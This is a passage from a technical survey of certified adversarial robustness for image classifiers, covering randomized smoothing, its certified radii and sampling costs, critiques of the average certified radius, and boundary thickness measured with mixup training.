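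The curved example shows why the input has to be close to the boundary. From $(0.6, 0)$, the straight line meets the boundary after 0.181, only 2% more than the true distance of 0.177. From $(1, 0)$, the line misses the boundary, although the nearest boundary point is 0.50 away.

Where the theorem applies, dividing the estimated distance by the largest possible relative error gives a lower bound on the true distance. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues computed bounds this way, and strong attacks found no adversarial example at a smaller distance. But they had to estimate $\sigma$ from experiments, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is right.

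## Certified radii from randomized smoothing

Verifiers and Lipschitz bounds work with a network's weights and layers, so someone has to adapt them to each new design. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers, which makes it usable on networks of any size or type. It obtains a guarantee by changing the classifier. In place of the original network $f$, it uses a smoothed classifier that adds random noise to the input and returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose:

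$$F(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate.

### From votes to a radius

For a neural network, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class, $A$.
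2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for $A$.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the probability of $A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return $A$ with the $\ell_2$ radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise, abstain.

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1 at about 0.84 and 2 at about 0.98. The second batch has to be fresh because a class that came first in one sample may have received some of its votes there by chance.

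In the shared example, the score at $(1, 0)$ is 2 and the weight vector has length 5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise adds a normally distributed amount to the score, with standard deviation $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. The score stays positive with probability $\Phi(2/2.5) = \Phi(0.8) \approx 0.79$. The ideal radius is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which equals the boundary distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two are equal for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing such a classifier does not change any of its predictions.

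Sampling makes the certified radius smaller. If the votes split in the expected proportion, the radius is 0.18 with 100 noisy copies, 0.33 with 1,000 and 0.393 with 100,000.

### Why the formula holds

Suppose we know only that class $A$ wins a share $p$ of the noisy copies around $x$. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and $A$ may lose votes. It loses the most if $f$ answers $A$ everywhere behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, because the cloud then moves straight out of $A$'s territory. For $A$ to have a share $p$ before the move, this boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, the share is

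$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other classifier with the same vote share keeps at least as many votes, so the radius is valid for all of them. It is also the largest radius that the vote share alone can justify, since the worst-case classifier does change its answer just beyond it.

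This argument treats all the other classes as one rival. If the runner-up has a probability of at most $q$, the multi-class formula can give a larger radius:

$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \Phi^{-1}(q)}{2}.$$

With two classes, $q = 1 - \underline{p}$ and the multi-class formula reduces to the earlier one. If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the two-class formula certifies nothing, but the multi-class formula gives a radius of 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

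Cohen and colleagues also mention a second proof, from later work by others, that links smoothing to Lipschitz certificates. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the probability of a class gives a score that changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. The gap between two such scores therefore shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the multi-class radius. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, not on the base network, so there is no need to bound it layer by layer.

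### What sampling costs

Sampling limits the radius even when the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label. After $n$ unanimous votes, the lower bound on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, this bound is 0.99993, so the largest radius any input can get is about $3.8\sigma$. The limit rises slowly with the number of samples, from $1.5\sigma$ at 100 to $3.2\sigma$ at 10,000 and $4.3\sigma$ at a million.

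Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 samples per image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours. The time grows in proportion to the number of samples. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) measured a rise from 39 milliseconds to 11.5 seconds per image as the number of samples increased.

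Using a hundredth as many samples makes the confidence interval about ten times wider. The effect on certified accuracy depends on the radius, the model and the dataset, so no general formula covers a single radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore analyses the average loss over all cut-offs for the vote share between 0.5 and 1.

Several groups have tried to avoid sampling at run time. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second network to predict the vote counts from the clean image. This network needs a single pass for each radius, plus 100 noisy copies to check the predicted class, but collecting the training counts took over 180 hours. Its radii are estimates, not certificates, because it can overestimate the votes for a class.

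Park and colleagues use held-out images to correct for this. They compare the network's top probability with a sampled lower bound on each image, find a correction large enough for nearly all of them, and subtract it from every later prediction. The resulting certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling. The method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 queries.

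Zargarbashi and colleagues also calibrate a test that uses one noisy copy per image. On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 passes each. The one-copy test accepted 56% with 51 passes each, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the full procedure only on the images that the one-copy test rejected raised the share to 72%, at an average of 829 passes per image.

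Both shortcuts weaken the guarantee. Ordinary smoothing has an error rate of at most 0.1% on each input, however unusual. The calibrated methods limit the error rate only on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues set this limit at 5%, so up to one input in twenty could be approved after an attacker has changed its prediction, and these errors could all fall on one class.

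### The certificate covers the smoothed classifier

The certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. On the curved example, $g = 3a + 4b - 1 + 5b^2$, the original classifier's boundary is 0.50 from $(1, 0)$. With noise of 0.5, class 1 gets 91% of the votes there, which gives a radius of 0.68. This radius is correct for the smoothed classifier because smoothing moved the boundary away from $(1, 0)$. But someone who certified the smoothed classifier and then deployed the original one could face an adversarial example only 0.50 away.

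A deployed smoothed classifier only approximates the ideal one, because it must also estimate its answer from a limited number of votes, one for each noisy copy of the input. Cohen and colleagues use far fewer copies for prediction than for certification. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. To keep the error rate at 0.1%, the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

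An attacker can exploit these abstentions. In the linear example, moving the input 0.39 towards the boundary stays within the certified radius but lowers class 1's expected vote share to 50.8%. A hundred votes are too few to distinguish that from a tie, so the classifier will almost always abstain. The certificate guarantees that the ideal classifier's answer will not change, but not that the deployed version will give an answer.

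### Noise against accuracy

The radius is $\sigma$ times a number that increases with the vote share, so more noise increases the radius only if the vote share doesn't fall too far. In the linear example, the two effects cancel. At $\sigma = 1$ the vote share drops to 66%, but the ideal radius is still 0.4. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the ideal radius is also 0.4, but 100,000 samples can certify at most 0.38.

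Image classifiers lose accuracy as the noise grows. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of 194, about a hundred times the largest radius it can certify. Networks trained only on clean images classify such noisy images very poorly. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.25$ and found that at least eight of the ten classes had an accuracy of zero.

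There are two common remedies. Cohen and colleagues train the network on noisy images, and their ImageNet classifiers certify 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Newer systems first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network of the kind that generates images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the certified accuracy of one such system on ImageNet with 10,000 samples per image:

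| Noise level $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The first row drops to zero because 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most $3.2\sigma$, or 1.6. At a radius of 1, the 52.4% is well above the 22.4% of LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz network discussed earlier, but LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic and needs only one forward pass.

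The same paper proposes choosing the noise level separately for each image. This is valid only if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified ball, so a second smoothed classifier chooses the level and certifies that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise level and for the image's class. On ImageNet, a fine-tuned version certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. At the first two radii, these results are better than those of the leading earlier method with variable noise but below those in the table's first row. The main gain over a fixed level of 0.5 is that some images get a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed level.

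More noise also lowers accuracy much more on some classes than on others. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing shrinks bounded decision regions and certain unbounded ones, because noise pushes more votes out of such a region than into it. In the curved example, class 2 occupies the inside of the parabola and loses ground to class 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with noisy training, raising $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 1 lowered accuracy from 67% to 22% on cats, but only from 92% to 68% on the most accurate class.

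All these radii are in the $\ell_2$ norm. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to about 2.3/255, whereas $\ell_\infty$ attacks can usually change each value by up to 8/255.

### The average certified radius and its critics

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), counting a misclassified input as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, just as the average boundary distance equals the area under the robustness curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues call on the field to stop using ACR in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

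Their first objection is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high average radius. One that always predicts "cat" gets every other class wrong, but its votes are unanimous on every image, so its radius on real cats grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

The number of samples can also change the ranking of two classifiers. For two equally common classes, with $\sigma = 1$ and a certification error rate of 0.1%, the critics compare a classifier that always predicts the same class with one that classifies every input correctly, with 90% of the votes.

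| Samples per input | ACR, constant answer | ACR, 90% of votes everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples the constant classifier stays ahead, because its radius keeps growing while the other's cannot exceed 1.28.

Easy inputs dominate the average because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1. Raising an input's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much as raising another's from 0% to 76%, while raising a hard input's share from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

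This matters because researchers have used the ACR to claim progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of the ten based the claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The ACR depends on vote counts and so has no useful gradient, which is why training methods optimise surrogates. These surrogates still favoured easy images. With plain noisy training, hard images produced larger gradients than easy ones, but with CAT-RS, which had the highest previous ACR on CIFAR-10, easy images produced gradients four times as large as those from hard images.

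To demonstrate the ACR's bias, the critics designed a training method that exploits it. Partway through training, the method discards images with low vote shares. It then trains more often on images with large radii and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify easy images. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
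|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The new method had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over plain noisy training. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than that of plain noisy training.

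Discarding the hard images was not the main cause of that loss. When each change was tested separately, discarding images left accuracy at radius 0 about the same at $\sigma = 0.25$, did not lower it at $\sigma = 0.5$, and lowered it by almost 5 points at $\sigma = 1$. Searching for harmful noise lowered accuracy at all three levels. The experiment shows that a method can reach a leading ACR while ignoring hard images, but it does not show that ignoring them always makes a classifier worse.

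Results from Mohapatra and colleagues independently support the critique. As $\sigma$ rose from 0.5 to 1 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on the worst class fell from 42% to 21%, but the average radius barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.50.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of samples and the same error rate, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. If these settings vary, they suggest reporting the distribution of vote shares, estimated with about 100,000 samples. One classifier is then better than another if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, more of its inputs have a vote share above the threshold. This ranking doesn't depend on the number of samples each paper used, but it will often place neither classifier above the other. In the table, CAT-RS and plain noisy training each do better at some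 radii.

The critics acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii, and the table supports this. For protection at a radius of 1, CAT-RS, which has the higher ACR, is a better choice than plain noisy training. ACR also remains in use. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports it alongside certified accuracy at separate radii, as an indicator of robustness across the whole test set.

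### Certified and observed robustness

A smoothed classifier is often more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues attacked one on ImageNet and found adversarial examples within $1.5R$ for 17% of images and within $2R$ for 53%, where $R$ is the image's certified radius. So for about half the images, the nearest adversarial example is at most $2R$ away. For the rest, it may be farther away, or the attack may have been too weak to find it.

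Part of the difference is statistical. The multi-class formula needs bounds on several probabilities at once, and the usual way to keep the total error rate at 0.1% is to divide it among all the classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each gets an error rate of one in a million, which widens the margin of error to about 4.8 standard errors. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the first batch of samples to merge the unlikely classes into one group. This usually leaves three to five groups, and with four the margin is about 3.5 standard errors. The number of passes through the network stays the same.

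They also point out that some earlier papers divided the error rate by two, on the grounds that only the top two classes matter. This is invalid because nobody knows in advance which two classes those will be.

The rest of the explanation is that the worst-case classifier switches abruptly from one class to another at a flat boundary, while real networks change their probabilities more gradually. If a probability can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, going from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 0.25, about twice the noise level when $\sigma = 0.12$. The worst case is then impossible, and Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius for a smoothed classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. The gain is greatest for uncertain predictions and disappears at high noise levels, where a transition over a distance of 0.25 is almost equivalent to an abrupt switch.

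However, the larger radius needs a valid Lipschitz constant for the neighbourhood of the input, which is as hard to obtain as for any other network. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, multiplying the layers' constants gives a constant of about ten billion. A gradient search near the inputs found only 19, but like CLEVER's estimate, this figure may be too low. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their larger radii as an explanation of the gap, not as certificates. They also measured observed robustness without attacking the smoothed classifier directly, so they probably overestimated it, and the gap may be smaller than it appears.

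A large certified radius is also an unreliable guide to choosing the noise level for a practical defence. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing against attacks that use only the classifier's answers. The settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy.

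## Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's class probabilities change along a path across the decision boundary. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure and argued that networks whose probabilities change more slowly are harder to attack. Delattre and colleagues used the gradual change in real networks to explain why smoothed classifiers withstand larger input changes than their certificates guarantee.

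### From two levels to a length

Take two inputs, $x_r$ and $x_s$, that a classifier puts in different classes, $i$ and $j$. On the straight segment between them, the probability difference $p_i - p_j$ is positive at $x_r$ and negative at $x_s$. The thickness on this segment is the total length of the parts where the difference lies between two chosen levels, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Boundary thickness is the average over many pairs:

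$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_s)}\left[\, \|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < p_i(x(t)) - p_j(x(t)) < \beta\}\, dt \right], \qquad x(t) = t x_r + (1-t) x_s.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 at points where the difference is between the levels and 0 elsewhere. The integral is therefore the fraction of the segment where the indicator is 1, and multiplying it by the segment's length gives a distance.

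The user has to choose the levels and the pairs. Yang and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$. At level 0 the two classes have equal probability, and at level 0.75 a two-class classifier gives them probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125. The range between these levels covers only the $x_r$ side of the boundary. A range from $-0.75$ to 0.75 would cover both sides and double the thickness on average.

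No formula gives the integral for a deep network, so Yang and colleagues sample points along each segment:

1. Draw a training image $x_r$ at random and attack it with PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm, aiming at a random wrong class. The attack takes 20 steps of size 0.2 and can move the image by at most 1. Its result is $x_s$.
2. Compute the class probabilities at 128 evenly spaced points on the segment.
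3. Add up the length of the parts where the difference lies between the levels.
4. Repeat for 320 images and take the average.

The attack takes about 40 passes per image and the sampling takes 128, so the whole measurement takes about 54,000 passes. AutoAttack can use that many on about seven images. Published thickness values also depend on the units. Yang and colleagues divided each colour channel by its standard deviation before measuring lengths, which makes the lengths about five times as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

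In the shared example, an attack of size 1 moves the input from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.4, -0.8)$, and the logit difference falls from 2 to $-3$. For two classes, a logit difference of $u$ gives a probability difference of $\tanh(u/2)$, which reaches 0.75 at $u = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$. The logit difference falls by 5 per unit of distance, so the thickness is $\ln 7 / 5 \approx 0.39$. Of the 128 sample points, 49 have a probability difference between 0 and 0.75, which gives an estimate of 0.38.

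For any two-class linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the same calculation gives

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\left(\ln\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - \ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

as long as every segment runs in the direction of $w$ and extends past both levels.

### Two kinds of margin as special cases

Training a support vector machine scales its scores so that the training points nearest the boundary score 1 and $-1$. If we choose the levels that correspond to these scores, about $-0.46$ and 0.46, the formula gives a thickness of $2/\|w\|_2$. This equals the margin, the width of the empty band between the two classes.

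Boundary distance is also a special case of boundary thickness. Let $x_s$ be the boundary point nearest to $x_r$, and let the levels be 0 and 1. The difference stays above 0 until $x_s$, because otherwise the segment would meet the boundary sooner. It also stays below 1, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1. The whole segment therefore counts toward the thickness, and its length is the boundary distance. Averaging this length over inputs gives the average boundary distance. Yang and colleagues take the minimum instead, which gives the margin of the dataset.

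### The scale of the logits

With an upper level of 1, rescaling the logits has no effect on thickness. With an upper level of 0.75, it can have a large effect:

| Logits of the shared example | Probability gap at $(1, 0)$ | Boundary distance | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Original | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Multiplied by 10 | nearly 1 | 0.4 | 0.039 |

Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the boundary in place but makes the probabilities change ten times as fast near it, so the band between the levels is a tenth as wide. Dividing them by ten would widen the band to 3.9, but the probability difference at $(1, 0)$ would then be only 0.10, so the segment would never reach the upper level and the thickness would be the full length of its class 1 side, 0.4. Thickness therefore depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the position of its boundary.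 Larger logits also widen the output gap, which makes the classifier look more robust, but reduce the thickness, which makes it look less robust.

In a confident network, thickness depends on only a small part of the path to the boundary. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network had a median logit gap of 14.4. If that gap shrank linearly towards the boundary and only two classes mattered, the difference between their probabilities would stay above 0.75 until the last 14% of the distance.

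### Narrow gaps and tilted boundaries

Rescaling can change thickness without changing robustness, but Yang and colleagues expect the two to go together because a network whose outputs change abruptly can fit a boundary into a very narrow gap between classes. They illustrate this with two classes of points arranged in 81 squares, like a chessboard, and padded with noise to 100 dimensions. A network trained on these points learned the chessboard pattern, in which neighbouring squares are 0.6 apart. They then shifted each square slightly up or down along a third axis. As the shift grew from 0.01 to 0.08, the network switched abruptly to a boundary that relied on the third axis, where a much smaller change is enough to change the predicted class.

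Tanay and Griffin (2016) described a similar problem earlier, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary is close to the surface that contains the data. The boundary tilts towards the data when there is very little regularisation (methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely).

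Two training points are enough to show the effect. The class 1 point is at $(1, 0)$, the class 2 point is at $(-1, 0)$, and the boundary passes through the origin. With weights $(1, 0)$, the points score 1 and $-1$, and both are at distance 1 from the boundary. With weights $(1, 4.9)$, the scores are the same, but the boundary is tilted by 78 degrees and both points are only 0.2 away from it. The second weight vector is five times as long, so by the linear formula its boundary is one fifth as thick.

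Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Among classifiers with a given thickness, the largest possible tilt stays the same or grows as the thickness decreases. To prove this, they take the most tilted classifier of one thickness and multiply its weights by a constant above 1. The new classifier has a thinner boundary and the same tilt, and it still meets the score condition, so the largest tilt at the smaller thickness is at least as great.

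The theorem limits how tilted a thick boundary can be, but a boundary can be thin without being tilted. For example, the weights $(5, 0)$ give an untilted boundary that is as thin as the tilted one, and both training points are still at distance 1 from it.

Tilting also explains why Yang and colleagues use attacks to choose the endpoints. The segment between the two training points crosses the tilted boundary at a shallow angle, and a length of 1 lies on the class 1 side, where the probability difference never exceeds 0.46. The thickness on this segment is 1, but in the adversarial direction it is only 0.2. When the team measured trained networks on segments between random images of different classes, every thickness was much larger than in the adversarial direction, but the training methods ranked the same. They take this as a sign that all the boundaries were tilted.

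Random pairs have another drawback. Suppose the probability difference rises and falls between $-1$ and 1 many times along a segment, at a steady rate. As the answer changes more often, the distance to the nearest change shrinks, but the share of the segment where the difference is between 0 and 0.75 stays at 37.5%.

### Thickness and robustness in trained networks

In their first experiment, Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), with a standard amount of it, or with mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, followed the same order for every network tested. The order of thickness was also the same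 on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

These differences in thickness may partly reflect differences in the networks' confidence. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and smaller weights make a linear classifier's boundary thicker even if the boundary doesn't move. Mixup's blended labels discourage near-certain predictions. Confidence may also explain why the boundaries became thinner each time the learning rate was cut during training, since networks usually become more confident as they fit the data more closely. Rescaling the networks to the same average confidence before measuring thickness would help show how much of the difference comes from confidence.

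The second experiment used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Networks trained this way often overfit, which means that they become much more robust on training images than on test images. The difference between the two robust accuracies is the robust generalisation gap. Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, using five common remedies for overfitting:

- a larger learning rate
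- weight decay
- an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights
- stopping training early
- cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image

All five made the boundary thicker. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and smaller robust generalisation gaps. The pattern held when the team lowered the upper level to 0.5, used smaller attacks to find the endpoints, or trained for 120 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 400.

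However, each remedy changes many properties of a network at once. Less overfitting could produce both the thicker boundary and the better robustness, without either causing the other. The shared example also shows that thickening the boundary does not always improve robustness. After its logits have been multiplied by ten, dividing them by ten again makes the boundary ten times thicker but leaves every prediction as vulnerable as before. The experiments support thickness as a sign of overfitting among networks trained in similar ways, but give much weaker support to the paper's conclusion that training for a thick boundary improves robustness.

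The endpoints also depend on the attack. For adversarially trained networks, Yang and colleagues raised the attack's maximum size from 1 to 2. They note that thickness falls if the attack is too small. In the shared example, an attack of size 0.3 would not reach class 2. A large attack can still fail for numerical reasons, such as vanishing gradients, so weaknesses in the attack also affect the measured thickness.

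### Why the average margin did worse

Yang and colleagues compared thickness with the average margin on the adversarially trained networks. They approximated the average margin by raising the upper level to 1 on the segments found by the attack. Thickness distinguished more robust networks from less robust ones, but the average margin did not. The minimum margin was even less useful, because every network had some images almost on the boundary. Thickness stopped separating the networks quite suddenly as the upper level rose from 0.9 to 1.

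Robust accuracy on a test set depends entirely on the boundary distances of the test images, so distance must matter for robustness. But Yang and colleagues measured distances on training images, where an overfitted network may do as well as a better one. They also used a fixed-size attack. A minimum-norm attack on held-out images would have made the comparison fairer.

Since only the upper level differed, the advantage of thickness must come from excluding the part of each segment where the probability difference is above 0.75, and so from how quickly the network becomes confident away from the boundary. That may be useful information about overfitting, but it does not measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

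### Mixup and the minimax theorem

Training cannot maximise thickness directly by gradient descent, because the indicator's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Mixup offers an indirect way. It draws two training images and a random $t$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

$$x = t x_1 + (1 - t) x_2, \qquad y = t y_1 + (1 - t) y_2.$$

A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck therefore gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". If the network matches these labels exactly, the probability difference between cat and truck falls at a constant rate from 1 at the cat image to $-1$ at the truck image.

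Yang and colleagues prove that a network with exactly zero mixup loss has the largest worst-case boundary thickness of any two-class classifier. The worst case is the pair of levels that gives the smallest thickness, among all pairs that are $1/c$ apart for a given whole number $c > 1$.

The proof is a counting argument. For $c = 4$, the range from $-1$ to 1 divides into eight bands of width 0.25. The parts of a segment that fall in these bands make up at most the whole segment, so at least one band contains an eighth of the segment or less. A function that changes at a constant rate has exactly an eighth in every band, so no other function has a larger minimum.

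The assumption of zero loss is very strong and can be impossible to meet. For example, three inputs might lie on a line, with class 1 at position 0 and class 2 at positions 1 and 2. The input at 1 should get class 2 with certainty, but it is also an equal blend of the inputs at 0 and 2, so it should get a probability of one half for each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a network with a small but nonzero loss comes close to the optimum. They also point out that mixup isn't the only solution. A probability difference that repeatedly rises and falls at a steady rate achieves the same thickness but is less robust. For ordinary mixup, the theorem applies to segments between training images, whereas their main measurements use adversarial endpoints.

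### Noisy mixup

The same paper introduces noisy mixup, which is meant to thicken the boundary between ordinary images and everything else. With probability one half, it replaces a clean image in the blend with random noise. The noise has its own label, "NONE", which becomes an eleventh class on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18. "Separate noise" is a control that includes the eleventh class but never blends noise with real images. The transferred attack uses adversarial examples made for a different network.

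| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Transferred attack, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Separate noise | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup thickened the boundary, and accuracy rose under every kind of attack. But a network that classifies only 11.7% of images correctly under PGD is not robust in any practical sense. The best model in Bunzel's comparison classifies about 75% correctly at the same perturbation size, even under AutoAttack. The network's much higher accuracy under transferred attacks doesn't make it robust, because an attacker with access to the network can compute its gradients directly.

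On corrupted images, the control achieves 3.6 of the 5.1 points gained, so most of that improvement comes from the noise class itself. Blending matters more against PGD, where the control achieves only 2.4 of the 9.7 points.

On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 1.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 72.2%. With a larger network, clean accuracy fell by only 3.8 points.

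### A test on 1,344 networks

Yang and colleagues compared at most a few dozen networks in each experiment. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings that included the architecture, batch size and training method. They computed the Kendall rank correlation between each of many proposed measures and the robust generalisation gap. The correlation for boundary thickness was $-0.02$, but it should be strongly negative if thick boundaries prevent overfitting.

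The training method explains much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues studied the gap only in networks with standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues also included ordinary training and two variants of adversarial training with different loss functions, TRADES and MART. Thickness correlated strongly with the gap among networks with standard adversarial training, but the average correlation within a training method was only $-0.17$.

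The robust generalisation gap is also hard to interpret when some networks aren't robust at all. An ordinary network misclassifies almost all attacked images in both training and testing, so its gap is close to zero, like that of an ideal network. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a low average loss on attacked training images, the correlation strengthened to $-0.50$. Across all the networks, thickness had a correlation of 0.32 with robust accuracy on test images, so it gives some information about robustness.

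The average true-class probability gap on attacked training images correlated more strongly with robust test accuracy (0.60) than thickness did, and it is simpler to compute because it needs no sampling along segments. Kim and colleagues' version of thickness averages only over images on which the attack succeeds. For a robust network, this leaves out many of the images furthest from the boundary, which may weaken thickness's correlation with robust accuracy.

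Later papers, including *Complexity Matters* (2024) and *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), cite these results as a reason for proposing other measures. *RDI* (2025) criticizes thickness for the computation it takes, because measuring it relies on generating adversarial examples. Using random pairs of images would avoid that computation, but the result would then depend on how tilted the boundary is.

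*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) extends the idea from class predictions to explanations that rank input features by their importance to a prediction. Here, thickness measures how reliably one feature stays ranked above another when the input changes. The paper derives bounds on this thickness that require no sampling along segments, and trains networks to improve the bounds rather than the thickness itself.

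### Measuring the boundary's shape and size

Two papers from 2026 measure the boundary itself, so the quantities they target don't depend on the network's confidence. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the next nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, so an image has a boundary close by in many directions. Thickness, as Yang and colleagues measure it, samples only one direction per image.

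Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. They left the relationship between curvature and overfitting, including Tanay and Griffin's account of it, to future work.

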